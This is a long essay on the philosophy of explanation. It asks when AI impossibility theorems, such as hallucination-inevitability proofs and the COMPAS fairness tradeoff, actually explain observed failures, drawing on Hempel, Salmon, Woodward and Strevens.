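# Which assumptions make AI impossibility theorems explanatory

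## What an AI impossibility theorem claims, and when it explains a failure

An impossibility theorem proves that, given certain premises, no system of a stated kind can meet a stated goal. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Researchers have since proved impossibility theorems about artificial intelligence. Some concern the tendency of language models, the programs behind chatbots, to "hallucinate", or produce fluent but false statements.

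Even a correct impossibility proof may be the wrong explanation for a real system's failure, but people often cite these proofs as the reason. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point to an online encyclopedia and a journalist that treat such proofs as establishing a fundamental limit of language models. The journalist concluded that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

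### The form of the theorems

Every impossibility theorem has the same skeleton:

P1, P2, …, Pn; therefore no system of kind S achieves X.

The premises include whatever the definitions of S and X take for granted, which is easy to overlook.

Turing's result illustrates these parts. Suppose a checker takes any program and any input and correctly answers whether the program will stop. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's text and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". When Contrary is run on its own text, whichever answer the checker gives about that run is false, so no such checker exists.

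The proof assumes that the checker is a program, because Contrary has to run it. It also assumes that the checker handles every program and always answers correctly. If the checker doesn't have to handle every program, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a checker that only handles programs without loops or recursion can be right every time by always answering "stops". A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion doesn't follow from the other premises alone.

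Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of the theorems that bear on the field, sort them into five kinds. A simple example of each:

- Deduction: no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.
- Indistinguishability: two generals whose messengers the enemy may capture can never both be certain that they have agreed on an hour of attack, because a general cannot tell a lost message from a delivered one.
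- Induction: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other (the "no free lunch" theorems).
- Tradeoffs: no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can avoid a dictator, respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant candidates, all at once (Arrow's theorem).
- Intractability: if, as most experts believe, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find, then no fast program can tell for every logical formula whether some assignment of true and false satisfies it.

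The survey also found that some theorems carry unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

Several kinds of proof can address the same failure. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapted an argument much like Turing's to language models, so theirs is a deduction result. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) instead contains a tradeoff result, and offers its comparison with the classic theorems of logic, physics and voting only as an analogy. Even if both proofs are sound, it is an open question which of them, if either, explains why a given chatbot invented a given court case.

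### Why a valid derivation may not explain

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model, in which deriving a fact can explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the model treats an explanation as an argument with true premises from which a description of the event follows. At least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs to be valid. Hempel thought such an argument helps us understand the event by showing that it was to be expected. An impossibility theorem with true premises looks like an excellent explanation by this standard, since it shows that failure was certain.

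Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with a set of arguments that meet the standard and explain nothing. The best known runs like this:

Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy.
John Jones is a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills.
Therefore John Jones does not become pregnant.

The conclusion follows, and one may grant that both premises are true. The general premise is essential too, as Salmon points out, because without it the argument loses its logical form. But Jones would not have become pregnant anyway. Salmon's test for this kind of irrelevance compares probabilities with and without the supposed explanation:

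P(pregnant | man who takes the pills) = P(pregnant | man) = 0.

Among women the two probabilities differ, so the same pills may well help to explain why Jones's wife is not pregnant. Whether a fact is relevant can therefore depend on the population. Salmon's other examples of explanations that cite an irrelevant fact include saying that a cold cleared up within a week because of vitamin C, when most colds do so without it, and that the moon reappeared after an eclipse because people banged pots and pans.

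The premise about pills can be necessary to the derivation yet irrelevant to the outcome, because it is necessary only given the other premises. If "no man becomes pregnant" is added, the conclusion follows without the premise about pills. A valid derivation gives one set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, but the outcome may have come about in another way.

### Validity, applicability and difference-making

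Anyone who uses a theorem to explain an AI failure is making three separate claims, often without noticing: that the proof is valid, that real systems satisfy its premises, and that those premises make a difference to the failure people observed.

Validity is usually the easiest to settle, but it can depend on what a symbol stands for. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, examined a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Their imagined learner receives samples of situations paired with human behaviour. It must find a program, below a fixed length, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argued that such a learner could also tell whether some short program predicts a set of labels perfectly or no short program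 does appreciably better than guessing, a problem already known to be computationally hard.

That step is valid if the samples may come from any distribution that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that (a person's chess moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess). So on Guerzhoy's reading, the proof is valid for arbitrary data, where it yields only the familiar result that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, but it has a gap if the theorem concerns human data.

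Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with "images from ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then make image classification on ImageNet intractable, yet engineers had trained a network to do it by 2012. The reasoning would also rule out learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is a trivial task. These examples do not show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they do. But the objection seems decisive against the proof as an explanation, because the proof depends on a premise that nobody has shown to hold for human data.

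That is a dispute over the applicability claim, the separate, empirical claim that a real system satisfies a theorem's premises. Xu and colleagues make this claim in a single step. They define a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer, reason that this world is part of the real one, and conclude that real language models must hallucinate. The step is fair in one sense, because the questions that defeat a given model have computable answers and somebody could in principle ask them. The theorem doesn't establish whether anybody ever does.

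Applying a proof that a system will behave well also requires showing that the system matches the proof's mathematical model. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes checking AI systems by formal proof while they run, and treats this match as something to establish separately. In one of Gopinath's examples, from telephone engineering, mathematicians can prove that the clocks in a model of a switching network will stay synchronized, but whether the proof applies to the actual network depends on its delays and wiring.

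Even if a theorem's proof is valid and its premises hold, it may not explain a particular failure. Suppose a plumber has promised to be at two houses on opposite sides of a city at nine in the morning. Nobody can be in two places at once, so at least one customer will be left waiting. This argument is valid and its premises are true, but that morning both customers wait because the plumber oversleeps until noon.

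The argument depends on the double booking, since without it nothing follows about anyone waiting. But the double booking is not a difference-maker, meaning a feature that, if changed, would change whether, or how often, the failure occurs. Had the plumber booked only one house, that customer would have waited just as long. On another day, with the plumber up at six, the double booking would be the reason somebody waited. So the same argument, with the same true premises, explains the failure on one morning and not on the other.

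An impossibility theorem can apply to a language model without explaining a particular error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the hallucination proof by Xu and colleagues, says the proof requires a standard of truth that can be defined independently of the models. Even if that premise holds, a chatbot may misdate a battle because its training text contained the wrong year. Correcting the text would correct the answer without changing any of the theorem's premises. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training data can produce hallucinations even on computationally easy tasks, and their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach.

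### Whether errors happen and how often

A theorem can also prove less than the failure people want explained. It may prove that a failure happens at least sometimes (an existence claim) without proving how often it happens (a rate claim). For example, a proof that a chatbot's error rate is never zero is compatible with one error in a trillion answers. If the chatbot gets 30% of its answers wrong, the proof leaves nearly all of those errors unexplained.

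Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that a single guaranteed error might be negligible, and proved that models err on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues answered that errors on infinitely many inputs need not be frequent. If you toss a fair coin until it lands tails, there are infinitely many possible head counts of 20 or more, but the chance of getting 20 or more heads is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. Similarly, a model may fail on infinitely many questions that hardly ever come up.

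They supported this with a theorem. For any source of questions and any set of acceptable answers, enough correct training data makes the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, with arbitrarily high confidence. The proof uses a deliberately crude learner that memorises the training answers to questions below a certain length and returns a blank for everything else. With enough data, almost all short questions will have appeared in training, and very long ones are rare. The learner still fails on infinitely many questions, but it is very unlikely to be asked one of them.

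Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the inevitability that Xu and colleagues proved. They have good grounds for denying that the inevitability theorem explains practical failures, but weaker grounds for blaming the data or the algorithm. The memorising learner needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions it must cover, and they say outright that their conclusion does not depend on whether anyone could realistically prepare such a dataset. If nobody could ever supply the missing data, the shortage looks more like another limit than like a fault in the data.

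Measured hallucination rates support the same conclusion as the coin example. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, but its net score of 67 implies wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of those it did not get right. The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies equally to all of these models because they are all computer programs, so it cannot explain why their rates differ. Much of the difference on this measure depends on how readily a model declines to answer when it does not know.

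Some theorems prove more than existence. Xu and colleagues mention a result by Kalai and Vempala that gives a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. But sometimes an existence claim is all that the question calls for. If someone asks why no company can promise perfect security, it is enough to cite Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, which concludes that deduction results rule out a 100% guarantee. The same results would be a poor explanation of why a particular product was broken into twice last month.

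For some premises, there is no simple way to test whether they make a difference. For example, nobody can build a language model that is not computable and see whether the errors stop. Philosophers disagree about whether a derivation becomes an explanation by showing how the outcome would differ if some condition were different, by leaving out every premise it does not need, or by showing that nothing could have prevented the outcome. They also disagree about whether every explanation of why something happens must cite causes. Michael Strevens's account, which removes unneeded premises, requires this. Accounts based on intervening in a system need not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

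## Explaining by saying what would change the outcome

One response to the case of John Jones and the birth control pills is that an explanation has to show how the outcome would differ if some condition were different. The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea into a full theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003). The theory is appealing when a machine is faulty, because someone who asks why a chatbot invents court cases usually wants to know what to change.

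### Woodward's conditions

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an explanation in Woodward's sense needs:

- a true generalization, E = f(C), that links the outcome E to a condition C;
- the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows;
- the values that E would take, by the same generalization, for other values of C.

At least one of those other values of C must give a different outcome. The explanation of Jones fails this requirement because no change in his pill-taking would change the outcome.

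Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U,

where U stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose a litre of water adds 2 cm and a gram of fertiliser adds 3 cm. Leaving U aside, a plant that got 10 litres and 4 grams stands 32 cm tall, and with 15 litres it would have stood 42 cm tall. This formula is nothing like a law of nature, and it may be wrong about other plants. Hitchcock and Woodward still count it as explanatory, because it correctly answers some what-if questions about this plant, such as how tall it would have grown with more water.

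The changes have to be interventions, meaning changes to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) quotes Woodward's full definition, which has four clauses. Suppose a gardener waters the plant to find out how water affects its height. The watering must change how much water the plant gets. It must override other influences, so that the amount no longer depends on the rain. It must not affect height by another route, as a high-pressure hose would if it damaged the stem. And it must be unrelated to other causes of height, which rules out a gardener who gives extra water only to the plants in the sunniest bed.

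Two reviewers of Woodward's book, Henk de Regt and Clark Glymour, complained that it defines causes by interventions and interventions by causes. Woodward had anticipated this objection. To know that the gardener's test is fair, you need to know about hoses and sunlight, but not, in advance, whether water makes plants grow. De Regt accepts that reply for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. Someone judging an AI theorem only needs to test them.

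Some explanations that meet these conditions are deeper than others. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth largely by a relationship's range of invariance, which is the range of changes over which it continues to hold. Hooke's law, for example, says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, and it holds until the spring breaks. Galileo's law gives the time a stone takes to fall from a given height on Earth. Newton's laws also give the time on Mars. They are deeper because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, which Galileo's law treats as fixed.

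Depth in this sense is different from covering many things. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases produces a law that covers more objects but gives no new information about falling stones. Depth and coverage are easy to confuse when discussing impossibility theorems. The hallucination theorem of Xu and colleagues covers every computable language model, but that coverage alone doesn't help anyone identify what a given model's errors depend on.

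Hitchcock and Woodward also require a relationship to hold under small changes from the actual values, not just a few large ones. A premise such as "the system is a computer program" has no nearby alternatives to try.

### Varying the system instead of the theorem

Woodward developed his account for causal explanations, but Hitchcock and Woodward note that a theorem's dependence on its assumptions is not causal. They suggest extending the account so that a derivation may count as a non-causal explanation if it answers a what-if question but the answer does not describe an intervention.

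Saying what would change an outcome can explain it even when nobody could make that change. Planets can have stable orbits in three-dimensional space but not in spaces with more dimensions, and nobody can alter the number of dimensions. This kind of explanation can also work when people can easily change the condition but its link to the outcome is mathematical. A town can build or demolish bridges, but whether a walk can cross each bridge exactly once follows mathematically from their layout. Many AI impossibility theorems resemble the bridge example, because an engineer can often change whether a system satisfies a theorem's premises, though not the theorem itself.

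The standard example, discussed by Lange (2013) in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical*, is a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Lange argues that the arithmetic explains her failure because it is necessary in a stronger sense than any causal law. Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, argue that the number of strawberries explains it, because she could have succeeded with 21 or 24. She would still have failed with 23 marbles or under different laws of physics, but on their view those facts explain nothing, because those changes don't affect the outcome.

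To support this, Jansson and Saatsi imagine someone who knows that it is mathematically impossible to share 23 strawberries evenly among three children, but has no idea which numbers can be shared. They doubt that this person has any explanation of the mother's failure. Someone who also knows that 24 would have worked has a thin explanation, and someone who knows the general rule about multiples of three has a good one. All three know equally well that the failure has nothing to do with what strawberries are made of, so that knowledge can't make one explanation better than another. The argument depends on an intuition about who has an explanation, which a follower of Lange may not share.

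Jansson and Saatsi make the same comparison with the bridges of Königsberg. In the eighteenth century nobody could find a round walk through the city that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that each visit to a piece of land uses one bridge in and one bridge out, so a round walk needs an even number of bridges at every piece of land. In Königsberg all four had an odd number. Jansson and Saatsi imagine officials who know this rule only for towns with four pieces of land and at most two bridges between any two of them (395 layouts in all), perhaps because they have tried out every layout. The officials' explanation is as independent of physics and building materials as Euler's, but it is shallower because it doesn't cover a town with a fifth piece of land.

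Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics*, drops the reference to interventions. In this version, the explaining statements must be true or nearly so, and they must entail the outcome or give it a probability. They must also support at least one claim that the outcome or its probability would have been different if the facts they describe had been different. Euler's explanation meets these conditions. Allowing for probabilities is useful with AI, where a change in conditions often alters how many errors a system makes without eliminating them all.

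Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, points out that even in pure mathematics, where we can't change an object, we can choose a different one. For example, to find the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, we can write the series forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2. If we choose the odd numbers instead, 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), each column adds up to 2n, and the sum is n². The same method works for both series, so the proof shows how the result changes with the series.

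Gijsbers also gives a mathematical counterpart to the birth control pills example. One can prove that 17 is divisible by 1 from the premise that it is prime. But numbers that aren't prime are also divisible by 1, so being prime is irrelevant. An impossibility proof can likewise include a premise that makes no difference to its conclusion.

### A fairness theorem with numbers

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no recorded offence in the two years after they were rated, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63%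 of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

It turned out that no realistic program could have satisfied everyone. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives this from four quantities, each measured separately within a group:

- the base rate, p: the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV: the share of flagged people who reoffend;
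- the false negative rate, FNR: the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag;
- the false positive rate, FPR: the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

In a group of N people, the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

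If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the program never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the program flags 210 of them. It flags 300 people in total, 90 of them wrongly, and 700 people do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 12.9%.

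Woodward's conditions require an answer for other values too, and the formula supplies one. With PPV and FNR held where they are, and the first group's base rate at 0.5, the gap closes as the second group's base rate rises:

| Second group's base rate | Its false positive rate | Gap from the first group's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12.9% | 17.1 points |
| 0.40 | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.45 | 24.5% | 5.5 points |
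| 0.49 | 28.8% | 1.2 points |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 0 |

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for programs that give each person a probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of the people who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

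y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. The factor p/(1 − p) plays the same role here as in Chouldechova's formula.

The different base rates explain why at least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups, but not which one, since that depends on how the designers tuned the program. Suppose the designers equalise the two error rates instead, so that the FPR and the FNR are both 30% in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the PPV is then 70% in one group and 50% in the other. The false positive rates no longer differ, but flags are now less reliable in the group with the lower base rate.

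The formula can also show how much of an actual disparity is associated with the base rates. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, though police may record some people's offences more readily than others'. If the Black defendants had had the white defendants' base rate, with their own PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 27.5%, and the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 21 points to 4. The base rates therefore look like a difference-maker for most of the gap. But the theorem did not dictate the numbers ProPublica found, because COMPAS did not have equal false negative rates. It missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones.

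In practice hardly anyone needs exact equality. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that if small differences are tolerated, many models can come close enough to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differ moderately, and they found such models on five real datasets. In the worked example, if the PPV and the FNR are 0.75 and 0.35 in the group with the higher base rate, and 0.65 and 0.25 in the other, the false positive rates are 21.7% and 17.3%, so none of the three measures differs by more than ten points. With the same midpoints for PPV and FNR, a tolerance of five points is not enough, because the false positive rates are then 25.6% and 15.0%.

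Better prediction also narrows the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates are 10% and 4.3% without any relaxation. But if the second group's base rate is 0.05, even the ten-point tolerance leaves a gap of more than 19 points at the original level of accuracy. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. How much the theorem matters to a particular court or bank therefore depends on its base rates and predictive accuracy, which have to be measured.

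### Which way the explanation runs

A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain the height, although one can calculate either from the other. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, show that mathematical examples are just as easy to turn around:

Mary divided her strawberries equally among her three children.
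23 is not divisible by 3.
Therefore Mary did not have 23 strawberries.

This is excellent evidence that Mary didn't have 23 strawberries, but it doesn't explain why she didn't. Craver and Povich conclude that mathematics has no built-in direction of explanation. The direction has to come from facts about the world, such as the fact that the children's portions come out of Mary's pile.

Jansson and Saatsi try to account for the direction of explanation without appealing to causes. If Mary has 23 strawberries, that settles whether she can share them equally among three people. But if we know only that she can't, we can't work out how many she has, because it could be 22, 23 or 25, for example.

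This works for strawberries, but it fails for the fairness formula, which can be solved in either direction. Given a PPV of 0.7, an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.3, the base rate has to be 0.5. We need interventions to recover a direction. If a court raises the score at which it flags people, the error rates change but the number of people who reoffend does not (unless the flag itself affects what they do, for instance by keeping them in jail). This fact about courts and defendants, rather than the algebra, is a reason to say that base rates constrain error rates and not the other way round. Craver and Povich seem to be right about this case. Their point doesn't undermine Woodward's original account, which always took its direction from interventions, but it is a difficulty for versions that leave interventions out. Gijsbers quotes Reutlinger as allowing that non-causal explanations may not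 generally have a direction.

Gijsbers argues that in pure mathematics, the direction of explanation comes from our definitions. Mathematicians call a collection countable if they can match its members one-to-one with some or all of the natural numbers. Given that definition, they explain why the pairs of natural numbers are countable by relating them to the natural numbers. They could equally have defined "countable" by comparison with the pairs, and they would then explain why the natural numbers are countable by relating them to the pairs. Gijsbers accepts that this makes the direction depend on mathematicians' choices. If so, the direction of explanation in a theorem about AI might also depend on which of several equivalent definitions it uses.

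### Supposing the impossible

Lange agrees that a different number of strawberries would have changed the result. According to Jansson and Saatsi, Lange objects to the claim that the explanation works by providing this information. The disagreement is partly about what is being asked. If the question is why the mother failed to share her strawberries, having 24 strawberries is a relevant alternative. But if the question is why she failed to share 23 strawberries among three children, the numbers are part of the question and only the arithmetic can vary, so one would have to ask what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by three.

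Povich, in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, reads the question in this narrow way and accepts the consequence. In one example, Terry has a trefoil knot in his shoelace, which no amount of pulling and threading can turn into a plain loop. Povich holds that if the trefoil had been equivalent to a plain loop, and Terry had spent hours trying to untie it, he would have succeeded. Povich acknowledges that it is controversial whether statements like this carry any information. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, any "if" statement that supposes an impossibility is automatically true, so it would be equally true that Terry would have failed if the trefoil had been equivalent to a plain loop.

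Reutlinger faces the same problem with facts that could not have been otherwise, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and lists three possible responses without choosing among them. One can defend the idea that claims about what would follow from something impossible are sometimes informatively true, deny that such facts explain anything, or admit that the theory doesn't cover every explanation.

The difficulty is less serious for impossibility theorems than it looks, because there is usually something else to vary. Nobody can say what would follow if a program did decide, for every program, whether it stops. But one can change the task. A perfect checker is possible for programs without loops or recursion, so the impossibility depends on requiring the checker to handle every program. As with Gijsbers's choice of a different series, the theorem stays the same and one looks at a similar case. The what-if approach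 adds little to the proof when the question already includes everything in the theorem, as when someone asks why no program can decide this for all programs.

### How much detail an explanation needs

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) raises another objection to the account. If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, then more detail is always better. A full description of a car's engine answers more questions about its acceleration than "the driver pressed the pedal" does. By the same reasoning, a complete description of a language model's internal workings would always explain its errors better than a theorem would, even if nobody could read the description.

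Woodward answers that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should be just specific enough for different states of the cause to match different states of the effect. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red is shown a scarlet card and pecks at it. "The card was red" seems a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

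Franklin-Hall replies that proportionality can't deliver this verdict. If the choice is between a scarlet card and a cyan one, the pigeon pecks only at the scarlet card, so the states of the cause match those of the effect perfectly and "scarlet" is proportional. Requiring the cause to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck rules out "scarlet", but it also rules out "red", because the pigeon would also peck if it were given food, tickled on the chin or electrically stimulated in the cerebellum. The explanation that meets this requirement would be that the pigeon saw red or got food or felt a tickle or received a current, which explains almost nothing.

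Woodward has since developed the idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that knowing the values of some broad quantities makes finer detail irrelevant, or nearly so. For example, the motions of a gas's molecules are approximately irrelevant once we know its temperature and pressure. The fairness formula is an exact case. Once we know a group's base rate, PPV and FNR, the program's code can make no further difference to the group's false positive rate. The code would help explain other things, such as why the PPV is only 0.7.

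This removes the automatic preference for detail, at least where such quantities exist. It helps less with the nearly empty explanations. Once we know that the pigeon met with something on the long list, the colour of the card is irrelevant to whether it pecked, so the list passes this test as easily as "red" does. Franklin-Hall thinks the problem is that the account puts too few limits on what can count as a variable, and the idea of making detail irrelevant doesn't supply those limits.

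## Explaining by removing premises that are not needed

The philosopher Michael Strevens keeps useless detail out of explanations in a different way. In *Depth* (2008), he starts with everything that influenced an outcome and removes whatever the outcome did not need. For example, if somebody poisons a sultan, the gravity of a heavy bystander slightly affects how the sultan dies but makes no difference to whether he dies.

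The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down true premises that together entail the outcome, in a derivation that follows the causes.
2. Delete a premise. If the others still entail the outcome, leave it out. If they don't, put it back.
3. Replace each surviving premise with a vaguer one, for as long as the entailment holds.
4. When no further cut is possible, treat what remains as the explanation.

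Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the example of a jar that breaks when somebody throws a cannonball at it. Deleting the premise about gravity doesn't mean supposing that there is no gravity. It means leaving gravity unspecified. It might then be strong enough to pull the ball down short of the jar, so the breaking no longer follows and the premise has to stay. Suppose another premise gives the ball's weight as exactly 2 kg. Without any premise about weight, the ball might weigh 2 grams, but "between 1 kg and 10 kg" is enough. So it made a difference that the ball was fairly heavy, but its exact weight did not matter. (Strevens also uses this idea to defend idealized premises, since a falsehood about something that makes no difference does no harm.)

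Here is a toy argument about a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs:

P1. The network runs on a certain make of chip.
P2. Engineers train it by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its errors.
P3. The network's input is the picture without its label.
P4. A coin toss sets the label for 10% of the pictures in both the training data and the test data.
Therefore the network's test error, the share of new pictures on which its answer differs from the label, cannot be zero.

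Where a coin toss sets the label, any answer is wrong half the time, so the error is at least 5%. The proof doesn't use the chip or the training method, so it doesn't need P1 or P2. It doesn't need a network either, because a person sorting the same pictures would do no better. It does need P3, because a system that could read the labels would make no errors.

How far we can weaken P4 depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the error isn't zero, we need only assume that a coin toss sets some share of the labels, however small. To explain why the error is at least 5%, we have to assume that a coin toss sets at least 10% of them. So a claim that some error exists and a claim about its rate can have different explanations, even when one proof covers both. The procedure also shows that the noise has to be in the test labels. Noise in the training labels alone would not entail the conclusion,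 because a learner with enough examples can sometimes average it out.

The toy conclusion is about networks in general, but Strevens's account began with single events. According to a review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he extends the account to general patterns by holding that a pattern and each of its instances have the same underlying causal mechanism. Label noise would then explain both one network's shortfall and that of every other network tested on such data.

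### Why the derivation has to follow the causes

Logic alone can't identify the premises that matter, because a simple trick can make any fact look necessary. If the chip happens to have a blue case, we can replace P4 with two premises, "the chip has a blue case" and "either the chip does not have a blue case, or a coin toss sets 10% of the labels". Both are true, and they entail P4 only when taken together, so the colour of the case now seems essential. Strevens uses the same trick to make a courtier's sneeze look like a cause of the sultan's poisoning.

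Strevens's solution is to require each step of the derivation to match a step in the causal process that produced the outcome. No causal process leads from a blue case and an either/or statement to random labels. The requirement also gives explanations a direction, since it rules out derivations that run from effect to cause. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he leaves this idea of matching largely to intuition.

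Deleting unneeded premises is not enough, as the double-booked plumber who overslept shows. Deletion would keep the double booking, which kept nobody waiting that morning. In a similar case from Strevens, a woman resolves to smash a jar if it is still whole in ten minutes, but somebody else breaks it first. Her resolve guaranteed that the jar would break but did not help break it. Strevens excludes such cases by requiring the premises to identify something that helps produce the outcome in every situation they describe.

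In *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, Hall (2012) argues that the book's definition of a causal derivation doesn't exclude idle guarantees. Hall imagines two neurons, A and C, that fire together. C makes a third neuron, E, fire and blocks the path by which A would otherwise have done so. E fires because of C, yet A's firing and the wiring together entail that E fires, while the wiring alone doesn't. Hall adds that A's firing changes the colour in which E fires, so A does causally influence E. He finds nothing in Strevens's definition that rules out the derivation from A. The requirement from 2007 doesn't obviously rule it out either, because A influences E whether or not C fires. If Hall is right, a causal derivation isn't enough to show that a guarantee helped bring about what it guarantees.

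### When two conditions are each sufficient

A what-if test changes the system, whereas Strevens's procedure changes only the description of it. The results can differ when two conditions are each sufficient for a failure. Suppose that, besides the random labels, a faulty camera leaves 4% of the pictures completely black, half of them of cats and half of dogs. If the engineers correct only the labels, the black pictures still cause errors, and if they repair only the camera, the random labels do. A what-if test that changes one condition at a time therefore finds no difference-maker for whether the network errs.

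The removal procedure finds two explanations. One list of premises mentions the labels and leaves the camera unspecified, and the other does the reverse. Each list entails that the error isn't zero, but no longer does if any premise is removed.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. The engineers can change both conditions together, which eliminates the error, or they can ask how often the network errs. The lowest possible error rate is 6.8% with both faults present, 2% if only the labels are corrected, and 5% if only the camera is repaired. Each condition therefore passes the what-if test by itself when the question is about the error rate.

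Removing unneeded premises can leave one explanation where there seemed to be two. Strevens imagines two guards who throw their scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, and both blades pierce his heart. Once the unneeded details are removed, each throw is described only as a blade being thrown and striking the heart. The two descriptions are then the same, so there is a single explanation, which does not specify which throw it refers to. Strevens thinks this is why we are reluctant to say which throw killed the man. Similarly, if two clerks each enter some random labels, the explanation is just that some labels are random.

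But then it isn't clear why the labels and the camera should remain separate. The premise "either some labels are random or some pictures are black" is weaker than either condition, and it still entails that the error isn't zero.

### Cohesion and its critics

Strevens excludes either/or premises of this kind by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways an explanation's premises could be true must form one connected group of similar causal processes. He measures similarity by fundamental physics. Both a rock and a sonic boom can break a window, but the processes are too different for "a rock or a sonic boom" to explain why the window broke.

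It is hard to know what counts as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some of the judgements the account needs. Wings of different materials must count as similar. But if Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's nearly identical rock arrives, the two throws must count as dissimilar, or Suzy's would count as a cause of the shattering. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens wants explanations to balance cohesion against generality and accuracy, but gives no way to measure any of the three.

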